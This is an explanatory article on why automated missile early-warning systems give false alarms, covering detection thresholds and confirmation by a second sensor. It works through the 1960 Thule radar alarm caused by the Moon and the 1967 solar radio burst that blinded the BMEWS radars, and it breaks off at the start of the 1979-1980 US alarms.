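# Rare natural phenomena and false alarms in automated early warning

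## How missile warning works and why it gives false alarms

A missile early warning system is the set of sensors, computers and command posts that a state uses to detect a missile attack and report it to its leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union began building such systems around 1960, when long-range missiles had cut the time between a launch and a nuclear explosion to about half an hour. Both countries' systems have at times given false alarms, which are reports of attacks that are not happening. Every report of a nuclear missile attack on either country has been false, because nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at them. The opposite error, failing to report a real attack, is called a missed detection.

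False alarms have three kinds of cause. A natural signal can look like an attack, as the Moon did in 1960, a solar storm in 1967 and sunlight on clouds in 1983. A harmless human-made object can fly like a missile, as a Norwegian research rocket did in the Russian alarm of 1995. And a fault inside the system can put an attack on the screens when the sensors have detected nothing. Such faults caused the best-known US alarms, which involved test data in November 1979 and a failed chip in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators on the June 1980 alarms, divides the causes in much the same way, into physical phenomena that resemble a launch, misread launches and equipment failure.

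### From the sensor to the President

A warning normally starts when a satellite detects the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor. The satellites sit about 22,000 miles up, where an orbit keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. The United States launched the first of its Defense Support Program satellites for this purpose in 1970 and retired the last two in September 2026, as Albon reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, began entering service in 2011, and a further generation is close to launch.

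*Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, describes the processing planned for the newest satellites, a constellation of at least 300 to 500 in low orbit. A detector array turns incoming infrared radiation into electrical signals, which form an image. An onboard processor searches the image for possible missiles and links the detections into a track, which records position, motion across the field of view, and brightness. Computers on the ground then combine tracks from several satellites with different angles of view into a three-dimensional path. According to Hart and Goldwater, the system in 1980 recognised a missile by comparing its infrared signature with those previously observed from Soviet missiles. That method works well for missiles that resemble past ones, but it has no built-in way to identify a heat source that nobody has catalogued.

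The satellites can follow a missile this way only while its motor burns. After that the radars take over. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo, so it tracks the object itself and not its exhaust. The first US radars built for the job were the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in Greenland, Alaska and England. By 2022 the Space Force's warning units had seven ground radars, according to the Space Operations Command directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022). Hart and Goldwater expected that in a Soviet attack, satellites would see all the launches soon after they happened. Coastal radars would pick up the submarine missiles within minutes, and BMEWS would pick up the land-based missiles several minutes after that.

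People handle the warning from early on. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* (2025) describes operators at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado calling out "Launch Yemen!" at the first heat signature and tracking the missile towards its likely point of impact. Their reports go to missile warning centres and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. Duty officers in several command posts compare what they see by conference call and bring in more senior people if the threat persists. The chain ends with the President, who alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons and can ask for military advice but does not need consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains.

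All of this has to happen within the missile's flight time, which is about 30 minutes for a land-based missile from Russia. Analysts estimate that the President would have less than 10 of those minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control of nuclear forces. Missiles fired from submarines close to the US coast might take half as long to arrive as land-based ones, according to the same primer.

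Some of this time comes from better sensors. BMEWS gave about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites raised that to between 25 and 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false warnings. A 1960s radar network gave three to seven minutes of warning for launches from submarines off North America.

### The detection threshold

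An infrared sensor's background always contains other sources of infrared radiation. Hart and Goldwater noted that some phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give infrared indications similar to a missile's, and that balancing sensitivity against irrelevant reports was "a continuing problem". The reason is statistical, and an example with invented numbers is enough to show it.

Suppose a sensor takes one brightness reading at a time. When there is no missile, the readings scatter in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When a missile is burning, they scatter around 4 with the same spread. The two curves overlap, so some empty scenes look brighter than some missiles. The designer has to choose a threshold, and the system reports a launch when a reading is above it.

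| Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 empty readings | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 14 | 16% |
| 2 | 228 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 cuts the share of missiles missed from half to about one in forty-four and multiplies false alarms by more than 700. No threshold brings both errors to zero, but a sensor that better separates missile readings from background readings helps. If the average missile read 6 instead of 4, a threshold of 4 would miss only 2% of missiles and still give 0.3 false alarms. New hardware does not always improve this separation. GAO lists separating a missile's signal from background clutter as harder in low orbit, because the satellite moves so fast relative to the Earth.

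The example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that the background varies at random and that very bright readings without a missile are therefore very rare. A reflection of the Sun, however, can be a strong, steady signal, and raising the threshold enough to exclude it may exclude missiles as well.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, acknowledged the trade-off in an internal instruction on missile warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026), published in July 2026 by the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, is the most detailed public reading of the instruction. The command divides warning into detection (picking out an event against noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference), discrimination (deciding whether the event threatens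 US interests) and notification of the command posts. Each has its own rate of "anomalous" reports. The command treats that rate as adjustable, but accepts that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

The command tolerates more or fewer false reports depending on the consequences of a mistake. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, it uses "assured" warning, in which operators report as fast as they can and commanders accept more false reports in return. This is reasonable when the usual response is to take shelter or ready the air defences. In June 2025, when Iran fired at the al-Udeid base in Qatar, the Buckley operators tracked the missiles and passed the data to air defence batteries. A false report there would have wasted a few minutes of some soldiers' time. For an attack on North America, the command asks for "unambiguous" warning, because a false report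 could contribute to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

The regional procedures also treat a missed launch as a worse error than a false report. An operator who fails to report a qualifying launch has committed a "mission failure", while one who releases a false report sends a cancellation. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, which guards against sending one by accident, but in a crisis the site commander may drop the second action. That action does not protect against misread signals, so its loss should not be overstated, but the safeguard may be missing when a mistaken message would do the most harm.

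Hayes has two larger worries. Regional and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in that equipment could mislead both. He also thinks building procedures around unambiguous information is "likely often misleading if not delusional", because information in a crisis is usually degraded. He seems right about the word "unambiguous", although a command can demand unambiguous warning as a standard without believing that it will always get it. The instruction dates from September 2011 and, as Hayes acknowledges, Strategic Command may have replaced it since. The trade-off it describes follows from the statistics, so it will apply to any replacement too.

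### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

The main US safeguard against a misleading sensor is called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command, control and communications describes it as confirming an attack with "two independent information sources using different physical principles". These are usually infrared satellites and radar. A second source is needed because, according to Space Operations Command, satellite warnings "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

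The gain can be very large. If satellites and radars each gave a false indication in one hour out of a thousand, and did so independently, both would do it in the same hour only once in a million hours. This calculation depends on independence, so it fails if a single cause can mislead both sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

A second sensor protects best against false alarms with natural causes. Sunlight on a cloud may look hot to an infrared detector, but there is no missile for a radar to track. A second satellite at a different angle also helps, because a reflection depends on the observer's position. Strategic Command rates its satellite coverage of a region as fully capable only if two satellites can see all of it.

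The second sensor may not help officers recognize a harmless rocket, because the rocket has a hot motor and a solid body, and both sensors will correctly confirm it. Officers then need its trajectory or advance notice of the launch. US procedures put planned US and Canadian launches in a separate category, along with scheduled foreign launches from US or Canadian test ranges. A foreign launch from elsewhere gets this treatment only if someone passes on the notice.

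A fault can arise after the point where the sensor data are combined. Having more sensors does not then change what appears on the screen, but people who can check the sensor data directly can still recognize the error. In June 1980, a chip failed in equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts, and officers at NORAD could see that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing.

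Confirmation also takes time. An officer who has a satellite report of a land-based launch must wait several minutes for the radars to confirm it, out of the 30 minutes such a missile takes to arrive. A launch from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time.

### Rare attacks and the decision to launch

How far anyone should trust an alarm depends on the quality of the sensors and on the base rate, which is how often the event really happens. If the event is much rarer than the things that imitate it, most alarms will be false even when the sensor is very accurate.

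Missile warning involves two base rates that are easy to confuse, that of missile launches and that of nuclear attacks on the United States. Launches are common. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, and hundreds may fly in a day during a war, so a report of a launch is usually true. A nuclear attack on the United States has never happened. The same crew and satellites can therefore be highly reliable on launches even though every attack on the country that the system reported was a false alarm. Tracking real launches every day also gives the crew no practice with a real attack.

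The consequences of a false alarm depend on a country's launch posture, the point at which it would be prepared to fire. Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor evidence alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The argument for it is that missiles in silos are fixed targets, and a country that waits may lose them. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) describes the Cold War reasoning that nobody would attempt a first strike if the victim could launch its missiles in time, because the attacker would gain almost nothing. This required keeping missiles ready to fire immediately. Podvig doubts that Moscow ever made launch on warning its main plan, though others disagree. He notes, however, that neither Russia nor the United States had officially ruled it out. US war plans have included a related option, launch under attack, since the late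 1970s. Usage varies, but the term generally implies firmer confirmation of an attack than launch on warning does, and it can still mean firing before the first explosion.

The alternative to launch on warning is to wait for detonations. The United States has separate satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which are much stronger evidence of an attack than a hot spot or a radar echo. A country that waits accepts that it may lose its silos and some of its command posts, and relies on forces that would survive, above all submarines at sea. In exchange, it can recognize a false alarm when the predicted time of impact passes without explosions. Under launch on warning, leaders must decide before that time.

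A commander can respond to a warning with reversible steps short of firing. In June 1980 US bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, because aircraft have only minutes to escape and starting engines commits nobody to an attack. A signal too weak to justify a launch can still justify a small, reversible step. The risk is that the other side may also be watching with its own early warning sensors, and have the same difficulty telling a precaution from preparation for an attack.

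## The Moon on the Thule radar, 1960

BMEWS gave its best-known false alarm within days of going into operation. On 5 October 1960, the rising Moon caused the radar site at Thule, in north-west Greenland, to report a missile attack to NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. Ray puts the report at alarm level five, then the highest, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command.

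Thule had four search radars, each with a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each radar sent out two flat fans of radio waves, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile rising from Russia would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer could estimate the missile's path and impact area from the position of each crossing and the time between them. NORAD's displays would then show the impact area and the minutes until the next impact.

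NORAD's staff treated the alarm on 5 October as false because no impact predictions followed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Defense Department, gives the same reason. It adds that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, also treated the alarm as false.

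The officers' reasoning was sound. A missile 2,500 km away, climbing at two or three kilometres a second, would cover the gap between the fans in about a minute, but according to Ray, the upper fan reported an object 20 minutes after the lower one. The missing predictions were not conclusive, because a blank map could also have meant an equipment fault. The display projectors gave trouble until about December, and Thule did not yet have the tracking radar that was meant to improve the predictions.

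### How a distant echo looks like a near one

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after time t comes from a distance of ct/2. The Moon is on average 384,400 km away, so its echo takes about 2.56 seconds.

The radar sends its next pulse sooner than that. ArmsNet, an online catalogue of military equipment, lists 27 pulses a second for the AN/FPS-50, the search radar at Thule. An echo from 5,552 km away can return in the 37 milliseconds between pulses. The catalogue also covers a later version of the radar, but the figure fits the original requirement. BMEWS had to detect missiles out to 4,800 km, according to Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, a history from Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that designed much of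 the system.

If every pulse is alike, the receiver cannot tell which one produced an echo. The simplest rule is to assume that it was the latest. That rule works for anything nearer than 5,552 km and gives a wrong answer for anything beyond, a problem that engineers call range ambiguity. With T as the time between pulses:

apparent range = true range mod (c × T / 2)

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. For the Moon at its average distance, the sum is:

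384,400 km = 69 × 5,551.7 km + about 1,330 km

By the time the Moon's echo came back, the radar had sent 69 more pulses. The echo arrived about 9 milliseconds after the last of them, the same delay as for an echo from an object 1,330 km away.

The figure of 1,330 km is only an illustration. The Moon's distance varies by about 50,000 km over a month, so its apparent range runs through the whole scale several times. The apparent range also depends on the pulse rate. At 26 pulses a second, the Moon at the same distance would appear at about 3,900 km, while a real missile at 1,330 km would still appear at 1,330 km. Radar designers often vary the pulse rate to expose such false ranges.

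A radar built to see 4,800 km could pick up the Moon, which is 80 times as far away, because the Moon is so large. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the Moon's distance returns about 40 million times less energy than the same object at 4,800 km. According to Stone and Banner, the development model for the BMEWS tracking radars had to detect targets of one square metre at more than 4,800 km. The Moon's disc covers more than nine trillion square metres and reflects roughly 7% of the radio energy that reaches it. On those figures, its echo would be more than 10,000 times as strong as that of the smallest missile the radar had to find.

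An echo that strong can also enter through a radar's sidelobes, the weak beams every antenna sends out to the sides of its main one. This probably explains why the upper fan detected the Moon only 20 minutes after the lower one did. At Thule's latitude the Moon climbs about 3.5 degrees an hour, and it would take about an hour to move from the centre of the lower fan to the centre of the upper one, so the upper fan must have detected it well before it reached the middle of the beam.

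In a passage of *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) quoted in Coldwarscapes' *SAGE* (2011), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains why the system mistook the Moon for a mass attack. The software was designed for fast-rising missiles and counted repeated echoes from one object as many objects. Echoes through the sidelobes added to the count. The apparent attack therefore grew as the Moon stayed in view.

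### Why the tests had not caught it

MacKenzie writes that apparently nobody involved in developing BMEWS had realised that its radars would receive echoes from the Moon. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, likewise calls it a problem that no one had considered during design. People close to the project certainly knew that such radars could reach the Moon, though the claim may be true of those who wrote the software. Stone and Banner describe early experiments in detecting the Moon with Lincoln Laboratory's radar at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts, the development model for the BMEWS trackers. On 6 June 1959, 16 months before the alarm at Thule, the Millstone site sent a recorded greeting from President Eisenhower to the Canadian prime minister by bouncing it off the Moon to a twin radar in Canada.

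The problem seems to have been that nobody turned this knowledge into a requirement. According to Ray's summary of the 1957 specification, the Air Force asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Lincoln Laboratory accordingly used the Millstone radar to measure echoes from meteors and the aurora and their effect on the false-alarm rate. Ray's summary does not mention the Moon, which is neither a meteor nor an atmospheric phenomenon.

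The tests also concentrated on detecting rockets. Engineers tested the Millstone radar and its computer on rockets launched from Cape Canaveral, and a prototype of the search radar in Trinidad supported missile tests from the same range. Engineers can learn from such trials whether a radar can find a rocket, but they learn less about what else the complete system will report as one, particularly at another site with different software and a different view of the sky.

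The schedule made matters worse, because the radar detected the Moon during what was effectively a test period, when its results were already going to NORAD as warnings. Thule reached what the Air Force called initial operating capability on 1 October 1960, but the contractor, RCA, still had to finish calibrating the equipment and run a series of tests. The Air Force declared the site manually operable on 31 December and automatically operable on 30 January 1961.

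The original plan also gave Thule three tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but budget limits left the site with none at first. Construction of a single tracker began in October 1960 and ended the following July.

It is surprising that something as regular as the Moon could cause a false alarm in a system that had been under construction for two years, but Thule's position may be part of the explanation. So far north, the Moon stays below the horizon for several days each month and never sets for several others. By calculation, one of the spells below the horizon ended around 1 October 1960, so the first moonrises after the system went live came that week. A trial of a month or two with the whole system connected would very probably have exposed this fault, though it would not reveal faults triggered by events that occur once in several years.

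### The repairs

Wainstein and colleagues mention "improved gating procedures", which filter out unwanted signals. Ray mentions a permanent fix that kept the Moon's echoes out of the computer. Stone and Banner give the details.

RCA first proposed a "low-perigee test". The perigee is the lowest point of an orbit. A missile's path, if it continued through the Earth, would have its perigee deep underground, whereas a satellite's perigee is above the atmosphere. The test presumably rejected objects whose computed perigee was too high for a missile. It removed most of the false alarms from the Moon, but not all. The rest probably got through because the computer calculated the Moon's path from false ranges, and some of the resulting paths would have looked like a missile's by chance.

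A Lincoln Laboratory team went to Thule in December 1960, and one member proposed a simpler solution: changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. A missile's echo returns within a few hundredths of a second, when the receiver is almost always still tuned to the pulse's frequency. The Moon's echo takes more than two seconds and arrives after the frequency has changed, so the receiver doesn't pick it up. The radar would need at least three frequencies, because with two it would sometimes have switched back to the first by the time the echo arrived. The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961, and the Moon caused no more false alarms.

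The frequency change is the better repair because it deals with the cause of the error. It marks each group of pulses, so the receiver can distinguish an old echo from a new one. The perigee test checks whether a computed path is plausible, but the path may be meaningless. The repair took longer than some accounts suggest. More than three months passed before the proposal reached NORAD's commander, whereas Wright says scientists solved the problem within a few weeks.

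BMEWS soon had other false alarms. Signal generators used in maintenance and vehicles driving near the reflectors produced electrical interference, which the radars reported as threats. These reports involved only one fan, and NORAD did not overreact. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and moved the generators into screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments set off alarms at both Thule and the second site in Alaska. These alarms were potentially more convincing because satellites are real objects at real ranges and crossed both fans. A modification in July 1961 stopped these alarms. None of this work prepared the radars for the solar storm of May 1967.

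### How far to trust the retellings

Writers have retold the Thule alarm many times, and several of the best-known details have little behind them.

The most quoted claim is that the computer was 99.9% certain of an attack. Wright repeats it. In MacKenzie's account, 99.9% was the certainty that alarm level five was supposed to indicate, so the figure was set in advance rather than calculated from that day's signals. Accounts of what level five meant also differ. Three business leaders, including IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Jr., were visiting the war room, and one of them later recalled being told that it meant an attack was "highly probable". Neither official history gives a percentage. No one could have measured one, because the system had been running for only a few days and had never encountered an attack.

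Accounts also disagree on the number of missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives "dozens", while Commonplace Facts (2025) gives nearly a thousand. The official histories give no number. US intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch about 100 long-range missiles by 1960, so a count of a thousand should have made officers suspicious. Commonplace Facts also reports that the system went live on 5 October and raised the alarm within minutes, but the site had been operating since about the start of the month.

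Sources disagree even on the date of the alarm. Stone and Banner give 6 September, but they also place it in the initial operating phase that autumn, which had not begun by then. The two official histories give 5 October, which is almost certainly right.

Accounts differ on who worked out that the echoes came from the Moon. In Stone and Banner's version, an Air Force captain at Thule suspected a malfunction and briefly switched off the transmitter in the sector that was producing the alarms. The echoes stopped, and the captain correctly concluded that they came from the Moon. The test would have ruled out electrical interference, which continues when the transmitter is off, but echoes from missiles would have stopped too. It could have identified the Moon only if someone noticed that the echoes continued for two and a half seconds after the switch-off. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile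 of the RCA engineer Brainerd Holmes, credits Holmes with working it out at home in New Jersey from a description over the telephone. Wainstein and colleagues say only that a later investigation confirmed the cause. All three accounts could be partly true, since one person could have recognised that the alarm was false and another found out why.

In many versions of the story, the deciding fact is that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the UN General Assembly. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, calls off the alert because the Soviets would be unlikely to attack while their leader was in the target country. The visit did take place, and someone may well have raised it, but the official histories mention only the missing impact predictions. These were also better evidence, because they concerned the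 objects on the radar and did not require guessing Soviet intentions.

The least reliable details are the military ones. A book by Marc Barasch, quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, describes aircraft taking off, crews fuelling missiles and fingers on buttons. It also calls the radar "White Alice", the name of a communications network in Alaska. Time describes bombers waiting on the runways. Neither official history mentions any of this, and it fits poorly with the statement by Wainstein and colleagues that Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Some minutes in Colorado may well have been frightening. MacKenzie describes senior officers running into the war room and staff hurrying the visitors out, which is compatible with the National Security Archive's judgement that people quickly understood the report to be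 false.

If the officers had believed the alarm, the first step would probably have been to get the bombers into the air. Wainstein and colleagues point out that BMEWS allowed Strategic Air Command to do this on an ambiguous warning because bombers, unlike missiles, could be called back.

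## The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, seven years after the Moon alarm, strong radio noise from the Sun swamped the BMEWS radars at all three sites. The radars might no longer have been able to detect missiles, and some US commanders suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming them. No witness has described missiles on the displays. Strategic Air Command prepared extra nuclear bombers for take-off before weather officers at NORAD traced the noise to the Sun.

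The fullest account is *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues. Several of them are retired Air Force weather officers, and some worked on the event at the time.

### The afternoon of 23 May

The noise came from a large, magnetically complex group of sunspots that had rotated into view about 17 May. Air Force forecasters expected it to produce a major flare, a sudden release of magnetic energy that emits radiation from X-rays to radio waves. According to Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, NORAD's duty forecaster, Captain Lee Snyder, said at the morning briefing that it might interfere with communications.

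Three flares followed within two hours, each with a radio burst. *Major Solar and Solar Induced Phenomena During the 20th Solar Cycle* (Jonah, 1969), a contractor's report for NASA, lists the bursts' strength at frequencies of 2,700 to 2,800 megahertz. The first reached only about 30 solar flux units (one unit is 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz). The second peaked at 18:39 Universal Time with about 2,400 units, and the third at 19:52 with between 5,400 and 8,000.

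The third burst was far stronger at lower frequencies. The Sagamore Hill observatory in Massachusetts measured 373,000 units at 606 MHz, the most anyone had recorded. About 1,000 units may be enough to disturb a mobile phone mast whose antenna faces a low Sun. Nobody was measuring the Sun at 440 MHz, the frequency BMEWS used. But an instrument at 184 MHz went off scale, and Knipp and colleagues consider it "virtually certain" that the burst was extremely strong at the radars' frequency too.

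The third flare was weaker than the second in X-rays, so X-ray strength alone would have been a poor guide to the danger to the radars. Knipp said in an interview for CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert* (2016) that the second burst degraded the radio links to the bombers and that the third began to affect BMEWS. Pratt's article says that the radars failed before the second flare and that this flare produced the record burst. The measurements fit Knipp's order of events better.

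Commanders who did not know about the flares then put additional forces on "ready to launch" status, according to AGU's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), the press release for the study. Meanwhile, NORAD's command post asked its weather staff whether anything was happening on the Sun. Snyder recalls answering, "Yes, half the sun has blown away", before giving the details more calmly. NORAD also learned that all three radar sites were in sunlight. The apparent jamming faded with the Sun's radio emission, and the extra bombers stood down without taking off.

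### How the Sun could blind three radars

A radar can detect an echo only if the echo stands out from the noise in the receiver, and a solar burst adds to that noise. Because the burst is not a reflection of the radar's own pulse, the frequency changes that had stopped the Moon alarms could not remove it. The interference covered all frequencies from 10 to 9,000 MHz.

A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. The noise power that an antenna collects per hertz is:

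added noise = solar flux × effective area of the antenna / 2

We divide by two because an antenna picks up only one of the two polarisations of the radio waves. The effective area is large along the main beam and small to the sides, where the sidelobes are. In a direction where the gain is 1 (0 dBi), an antenna at 440 MHz has an effective area of 0.037 square metres, a little over half a sheet of A4 paper.

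If the flux at 440 MHz was also 373,000 solar flux units and the receiver's normal noise temperature was 500 kelvin, a plausible value for a good receiver of the time, the Sun would have raised the noise about a hundredfold through an effective area of only half a sheet of paper. An echo would have had to be a hundred times stronger to stand out. Because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, a radar with a normal range of 4,800 km would have reached only about 1,500 km. With the Sun in the main beam and an effective area of 1,000 square metres, the range would have fallen to little more than 100 km.

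Knipp and colleagues write that some BMEWS antennas pointed directly at the setting Sun, which may be right for the English site. But when the third burst peaked, the Sun was by calculation nearly 30 degrees above the horizon at Thule and about 40 degrees in Alaska, far above the search beams. At those two sites, most of the noise probably came in through the antennas' sidelobes, which the paper also mentions.

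The burst reached every point on the sunlit side of the Earth within a few hundredths of a second, and all three radars used the same frequency. This made it a common-cause failure, against which the distance between the sites gave no protection. The season also mattered, because the far north has almost continuous daylight in late May. At the same hour in December, the Earth would have shielded Thule and the English site.

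### The burst and the geomagnetic storm

Popular accounts often describe the whole episode as one solar storm, but the eruptions affected the Earth in several ways and at different times.

| What left the Sun | Time to reach the Earth | Effect in May 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio burst | 8 minutes | Noise in radar receivers |
| X-rays and extreme ultraviolet | 8 minutes | Shortwave radio fades on the sunlit side |
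| Fast protons | 20 minutes to a few hours | Shortwave radio fails in the polar regions, from about 23:30 on 23 May |
| Clouds of magnetised gas | 1 to 4 days, here about 40 hours | Geomagnetic storm from 25 May, with more radio failures and trouble tracking satellites |

Only the radio burst explains the noise in BMEWS on 23 May. National Geographic's *How Sun-Watchers Stopped World War III in 1967* attributes the noise to charged particles and the geomagnetic disturbances they created, but the geomagnetic storm began almost two days after the alert, too late to have caused it. The storm was the eighth largest on record by a standard magnetic index. People saw the northern lights in New Mexico, and the heated upper atmosphere expanded and slowed satellites in low orbits.

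That afternoon, X-rays from the flares ionised the upper atmosphere, which then absorbed shortwave signals instead of reflecting them back to the ground. Strategic Air Command's main radio system for controlling its bombers used shortwave, so the flares impaired it and the warning radars at about the same time.

### Why the noise looked like an attack

The radars lost much of their range, and people attributed the loss to hostile action. As far as the surviving accounts show, the radars gave no false reports, unlike in 1960. Astronomy's *May 23, 1967* (2026) states that the military interpreted the interference as an incoming Soviet attack. Knipp and colleagues go less far, describing only suspected jamming, which commanders regarded as a potential act of war in itself.

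The suspicion was reasonable because a state planning a surprise attack would have good reason to jam its opponent's radars first. International tension was also high, with the June war in the Middle East less than two weeks away. The absence of impact predictions had resolved the 1960 alarm, but it could not do so in 1967 because a jammed radar might produce none during a real attack either. Officers also did not yet have the Defense Support Program satellites to consult.

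The loss of range also meant that if the Soviet Union had fired missiles that afternoon, BMEWS might have detected them late or not at all. Learning that the Sun was responsible removed the reason to suspect an attack but did not restore the radars' range. In Jonah's table, the third burst lasts between 74 and 93 minutes.

Knipp and colleagues point out that radar operators in the Second World War had mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming. By May 1967, the Air Force had people whose job was to know about such noise.

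### How close it came to war

AGU claimed in a press release that the United States "avoided a potential nuclear weapon exchange". There is excellent evidence for the solar event but much weaker evidence for the military crisis.

Observatories and satellites recorded the flares and the bursts as they happened, and scientists published the measurements within two years. The earliest written evidence of the military side that Knipp and colleagues cite is a passage from Air Force documents of the early 1980s. They quote it from *USAF Space Weather Support* (1995), a conference paper by Citrone. The passage calls the event a "near incident" and describes "drastic impacts" on NORAD's warning systems and "uninformed decisions" by agencies that did not know about the solar activity. The quoted text does not mention jamming or bombers.

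Those details come from people's memories. Some of the paper's authors were present or helped to analyse the event afterwards, and they attest to the suspicion of jamming. For the aircraft, the paper relies on online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, who headed the solar forecasters and died in 2015. The tributes credit the forecasters with information that let aircraft engines cool. Anderson's obituary, published by Dignity Memorial, describes the forecast centre but not the alert. Pratt reports that there are no detailed accounts of what happened at each bomber base, though some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway.

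The forecasters' account has some support from outside their group. Al Buckles, the emergency action controller on duty at Strategic Air Command, told National Geographic that he remembers a conference call with NORAD and the Pentagon in which the participants settled on a natural cause after about ten minutes. He said that nobody called the President and that the planes stayed on the ground. Pratt gives a longer time, saying that commanders were confident of the solar explanation within an hour of the radar failure. Both could be true if the staff on the call reached their conclusion before the bases stood down. But these are recollections from nearly 50 years later, and the forecasters and their former colleagues have an interest in a story about their own success.

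Even if the 1967 accounts are right in every detail, the crews took a step that they often practised. In Strategic Air Command's exercises, crews ran to their aircraft at the first level, "Alpha", started the engines at the second, taxied to the runway at the third, and took off at the fourth, "Delta". The 1967 accounts describe something between the second and third levels.

Knipp and colleagues argue that launching the bombers would have been dangerous, because it could have provoked the Soviet Union and because the disturbed radio links would have made them hard to recall. They add that crews trained to complete their mission unless clearly recalled. The concern about provocation is fair, but the one about recall applies mainly to crews who already had an order to attack. Under a procedure called positive control, bombers launched on a warning had to turn back at a set point unless they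 received a coded order to continue, and a radio blackout would have blocked that order too.

Knipp was more cautious in the CBS interview than the press release was. "Were we on the verge or were cooler heads prevailing all along?" she asked, and said she had no way of knowing. A real alert probably took place, and the solar reports probably helped to end it, but there is no public evidence that anyone was close to ordering an attack. In 2017 Knipp still hoped that more official documents would become accessible. A log from the command posts could strengthen or weaken these conclusions.

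### Solar reports as a safeguard

The Air Force had started predicting solar activity partly because the Sun and the aurora interfered with some of NORAD's radars. Trial forecasts began in 1962. The Solar Forecast Center opened in the autumn of 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and soon moved into NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, where it operated around the clock. By May 1967 it was receiving reports from four observatories in the United States and others in Greece and the Philippines.

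The centre issued forecasts at 03:00, 09:00, 15:00 and 21:00 Universal Time and routinely briefed NORAD. The third burst peaked between two of these forecasts, so the explanation had to come from live observations, which arrived by telephone and teletype. No forecast could have given the burst's exact time, because radio waves travel at the speed of light and the first sign of a burst reaches the observatory and the radar at the same time. The geomagnetic storm was easier to predict, and the centre correctly forecast in its bulletin that it would occur within 36 to 48 hours.

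Having the forecasters in the same building as NORAD's command post clearly helped, but the connection between organisations was a weak point. NORAD and Strategic Air Command shared warning data but could act on it independently, and Knipp told CBS that their information was apparently crossing at the Pentagon. Strategic Air Command could therefore be preparing bombers while forecasters in Colorado were explaining why it did not need to.

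The Air Force expanded the service after the storm. In 1973 it moved the forecast centre to Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, mainly to use the computers there, though the move also brought the centre closer to Strategic Air Command. By 1994 a single squadron in Colorado provided dedicated space-weather support to all the US armed services. Knipp and colleagues reported in 2016 that the Air Force monitored solar radio emission from Australia, Italy, Massachusetts and Hawaii at eight fixed frequencies, including 410 MHz, which is close to the BMEWS frequency that nobody was monitoring in 1967.

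Forecasters also send warnings directly to operational units. On 15 July 2002, the Air Force's Space Weather Operations Center observed a strong flare with several radio bursts and alerted the 614th Space Operations Group. A NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that solar noise had produced false incoming targets. Solar interference can therefore cause false detections as well as reduce a radar's range. In both cases, operators can learn from a prompt report that the radar is unreliable, but they still need another sensor to find out whether missiles are coming.

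## The US false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The Moon and the Sun set off the alarms of 1960 and 1967. The alarms that reached senior US officials in 1979 and 1980 had other causes, including test data and a failed chip. But duty officers still spent most of their time on real sensor detections. Hart and Goldwater counted the conference calls in which officers evaluated these detections.

| Period | Routine calls | Calls on possible threats to North America |
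|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

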